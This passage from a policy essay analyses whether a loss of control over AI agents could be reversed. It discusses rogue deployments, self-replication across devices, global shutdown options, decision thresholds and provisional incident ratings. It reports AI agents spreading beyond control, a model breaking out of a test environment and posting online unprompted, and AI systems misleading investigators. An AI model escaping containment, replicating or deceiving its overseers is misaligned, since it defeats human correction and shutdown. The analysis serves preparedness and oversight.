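This is a good form for a forecast because it includes how hard the defenders would have to try. The incidents that followed in the summer were broadly consistent with it, since people could switch the agents off once they knew where the agents were running. METR did not intend the forecast to hold for long, because it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The companies' cooperation also had limits, since they could withdraw without public notice and have private information removed.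 METR says its need for good relations with them influenced some of its decisions.

METR studied agents inside companies, where staff control the computers. Recovery would be harder if an AI system could survive on computers outside their control. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported in October that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices. Such a system would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, though its copies might take days to double. If they doubled every three days, there would be about a thousand times as many after a month, so the number defenders had to find would depend heavily on how soon the defenders noticed.

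Tests like these provide limited evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. The review rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of the ability in question, and whether its findings would hold in real use. None of the studies scored high on the last criterion. Only two examined whether models could replicate themselves, and their results conflicted.

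Better experiments can only partly solve this problem. Researchers may have no responsible way to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, because they cannot release a model into the world to find out whether anyone can get it back. The review's usual verdict, "weakly plausible", describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability, so an official who needs a probability would still have to estimate one.

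Society's side of the estimate is easier to test. A hospital can try working without its AI system for a day, and a company can stage an intrusion and measure how long its monitoring team takes to notice. Governments can also rehearse their decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior U.S. national security officials. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the participants had to recommend a response to the president.

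Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. Many said that if a rogue AI was responsible, it had already spread so widely that an effective response might be "nearly impossible". Participants asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis.

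The exercise is better evidence about decision-making than about containment. The scenario specified how far the AI agents had spread, so the participants' pessimism does not show that real agents could spread that far. But their disagreement over whom to blame suggests that a government could lose days even if it had the technical means to respond. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, and they recommend that developers hold regular exercises. A single exercise can reveal that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown, and repeated ones would also show whether decisions were getting faster.

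### Could people shut it down everywhere?

Containing an AI system that had already spread around the world might require worldwide measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, considers three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice:

- **Electromagnetic pulses** from nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage the electronics that the AI system needs. Their effect is highly uncertain because buildings and modern equipment provide varying protection. They would also damage critical infrastructure and could provoke nuclear retaliation.
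- **A global internet shutdown** could make it harder for the AI system to spread and coordinate. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work, and even an incomplete one would severely disrupt essential services.
- **Specialised AI tools** could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. They would do less harm to infrastructure, but they are still speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

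Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide, and that even combining them might not be enough. This supports a low estimate for the containment step, at least in a world that has not prepared.

Vermeer's paper does not show that such a loss would be irreversible. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and anything that would require lengthy negotiations during the crisis. He notes that more options would be available if governments had already coordinated their plans. Governments therefore have reason to start those talks early, and analysts have reason to ask whether they have taken place.

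A drastic response could also cause an irreversible loss of its own. The pulses, for example, could start a nuclear war from which people never recovered. Even without a war, people would lose electronics they needed for their own recovery, and they could not be sure the AI system had lost more than they had.

### What twenty recoveries would prove

Past experience may seem a simpler basis for a forecast. Suppose people have lost control of AI systems twenty times and regained it every time. If each loss had a probability *q* of being irreversible, the chance of twenty recoveries in a row would be (1 − *q*)^20. To find the highest failure rate that is compatible with this record at 95% confidence, one sets that chance to 5%:

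(1 − *q*)^20 = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Twenty recoveries in a row therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 14%. If the true rate were 5%, a run of twenty would still occur more than a third of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take 299 recoveries without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

Even these limits apply only if future AI systems resemble past ones. If twenty pedestrians cross a bridge safely, an engineer learns little about whether it will hold a lorry. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but ten recoveries from the same fault in the same model may provide little more evidence than one.

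The count is also biased because it leaves out losses that nobody has noticed, which may include the hardest to reverse. It could never include a loss that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to count it. A long series of recoveries is good evidence that people can handle the kinds of incident they have already had, but much weaker evidence that they could handle a new kind.

### When a drastic response is worth its cost

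Officials may have to act without a precise estimate of the probability of irreversibility, so it helps to know how high that probability must be before a drastic response is worthwhile. Suppose a response would cause a loss of *C* but would certainly avert an irreversible loss of *L*. If officials do nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of irreversibility. Responding therefore has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

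For example, if a month without networks would cost $5 trillion and a permanent loss of control would be as bad as losing $500 trillion, the threshold is 5/500, or 1%. All these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Assumptions | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|
| The response costs $5 trillion and the loss is worth $500 trillion | 1% |
| The response costs $20 trillion | 4% |
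| The loss is worth $50 trillion, because people would live comfortably without control | 10% |
| The loss is worth $50,000 trillion, because it includes future generations | 0.01% |
| The response works only one time in five | 5% |
| The response works one time in five and has a 0.5% chance of causing an equally large irreversible loss | 7.5% |

Each row differs from the first only in the way described. In the last row, the response's own risk adds $2.5 trillion (0.5% of $500 trillion) to its cost, bringing the total to $7.5 trillion. The response has a one-in-five chance of averting the loss, so the threshold is 7.5/(0.2 × 500) = 7.5%.

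Two officials who agree completely about the AI system could still choose different probability thresholds. One might choose 0.01% because they count future generations, and the other 10% because they think a comfortable life without control would not be so bad. More tests of AI systems would not settle that disagreement, but they would help determine whether the probability is 0.5% or 5%, which would decide the matter at a threshold of 1%.

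The formula also shows why no single probability should trigger every kind of response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority, but 5% is far too high a threshold for an inexpensive measure. If a monitoring programme cost $5 billion and had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of averting the $500 trillion loss, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss was above 0.1%.

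Gruetzemacher is much more cautious about the most drastic measures. He would require extremely high-confidence verification before anyone shut down power and other critical infrastructure on a wide scale, which is hard to reconcile with acting at 1%. His caution makes more sense if the response often fails or does permanent damage, as in the last row. False alarms also support it, because a society that shut down its infrastructure ten times in a decade would run out of reserves and patience, and the tenth shutdown would do far more harm than the first.

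### When the evidence would come too late

Passing the threshold does not always mean that officials should act at once. Suppose the probability of irreversibility is 2%, twice the threshold in the first row of the table, and investigators will know by tomorrow whether the loss is irreversible without a shutdown. Shutting down the networks today would cost $5 trillion. If officials wait, there is only a 2% chance they will need the shutdown, but by then it may no longer work.

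If there is a 10% chance that the opportunity disappears overnight, waiting has an expected cost of 0.02 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 500) = $1.1 trillion, so officials should wait. If that chance is 60%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.02 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 500) = $6 trillion, so they should act today. The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 50%. If the probability of irreversibility were 10% instead of 2%, officials should act today if the chance of losing the opportunity exceeded about 9%.

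This calculation assumes that tomorrow's answer will be reliable, but an AI system working against human control may try to mislead or delay investigators. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that officials are unlikely to get high-confidence verification quickly, and that some losses of control may unfold faster than people can make decisions. He suggests that emergency protocols may need to make shutdown the default when nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure.

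Such a default prevents the opportunity from being lost while everyone waits for orders. But an ordinary communications failure could also set it off, and mistakenly shutting down the power supply could kill many people. Gruetzemacher therefore considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most destructive measures, though he would allow them in extreme cases, with extreme thresholds. They are much easier to defend for isolating a single data centre, which staff can reconnect the next morning.

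### A provisional classification

Officials can neither wait for proof nor reliably predict the outcome, so they could classify a loss of control provisionally and revise the classification as they learn more. Each classification would include an estimated probability that the loss is irreversible, the evidence for that estimate and the time of the next review. Officials could then raise the estimate from 4% on Monday to 17% on Tuesday without implying that the first estimate was a mistake.

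In an invented example, an AI system that processes payments in many countries stops following instructions. Officials assume that an attempt to isolate it would fail 90% of the time if the loss of control were irreversible and 20% of the time if it were recoverable. They also assume that engineers would find a working backup in 5% of irreversible cases and 60% of recoverable ones.

| Time | News | Probability that the loss is irreversible |
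|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | The system ignores instructions | 1% |
| Monday evening | An attempt to isolate it fails | 4% |
| Tuesday | A different attempt fails | 17% |
| Wednesday | Engineers find a backup that they control | 2% |

If officials had set their threshold for a network shutdown at 5%, they would have ordered one on Tuesday and learned on Wednesday that it had probably been unnecessary. With a threshold of 20%, they would have waited, and waiting would have turned out well. If the engineers had found no backup, however, waiting might have been disastrous. The classification cannot remove this dilemma, but it records what officials knew when they decided, so later critics can judge the decision by that evidence as well as by the outcome.

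The most informative evidence about whether an event is recoverable often comes from trying to correct it. The highest warning level that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose includes the condition that corrective measures are ineffective, which nobody can know before trying some. Officials therefore have a reason to try inexpensive, reversible measures early, even when they expect them to fail. Varying the measures helps, because a second failure of the same method adds little information.

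Nuclear regulators already use provisional ratings. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on the international scale on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March and level 7, the highest, on 12 April. On 12 March, while the rating was still 4, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. Waiting for the final rating would have delayed that order by a month.

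Critics can object that provisional classification encourages both false alarms and delay. A cautious official may raise the level at every odd event, until nobody takes the higher levels seriously. Another official may treat "provisional" as permission to wait for the next review. Stricter evidence requirements would reduce the false alarms but lengthen the delays.

The warnings before the summer of 2026 suggest that delay is a real danger. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from that August, argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new. In April, for example, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without being told to. The details were deep in a 244-page document, and few policymakers reacted. The essay suggests that the July incidents got more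 attention partly because the companies themselves stressed the importance of what had happened.

The essay picks out warnings in hindsight and leaves out those that led to nothing, so it cannot show how many false alarms officials would have had to accept to act on the correct warnings. It still suggests that a provisional label would accomplish little if nobody listened to the office that issued it, or if no action depended on the label.

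Officials can limit both problems by deciding beforehand what each level requires. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set clear escalation protocols, and Bengio and colleagues call for red lines that people can apply in practice. A low estimate might require only an early report. The European Commission's draft would similarly have providers report within two days, before they know whether a disruption is irreversible. A higher estimate might require a company to isolate the system, and the government would consider a national shutdown only if the estimate were much higher still.

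The protocol could also raise the level automatically if nobody has shown by the next review that recovery is under way. Officials could then no longer delay a response by doing nothing. This would produce some false alarms, so the automatic increases should trigger only measures that are easy to undo.
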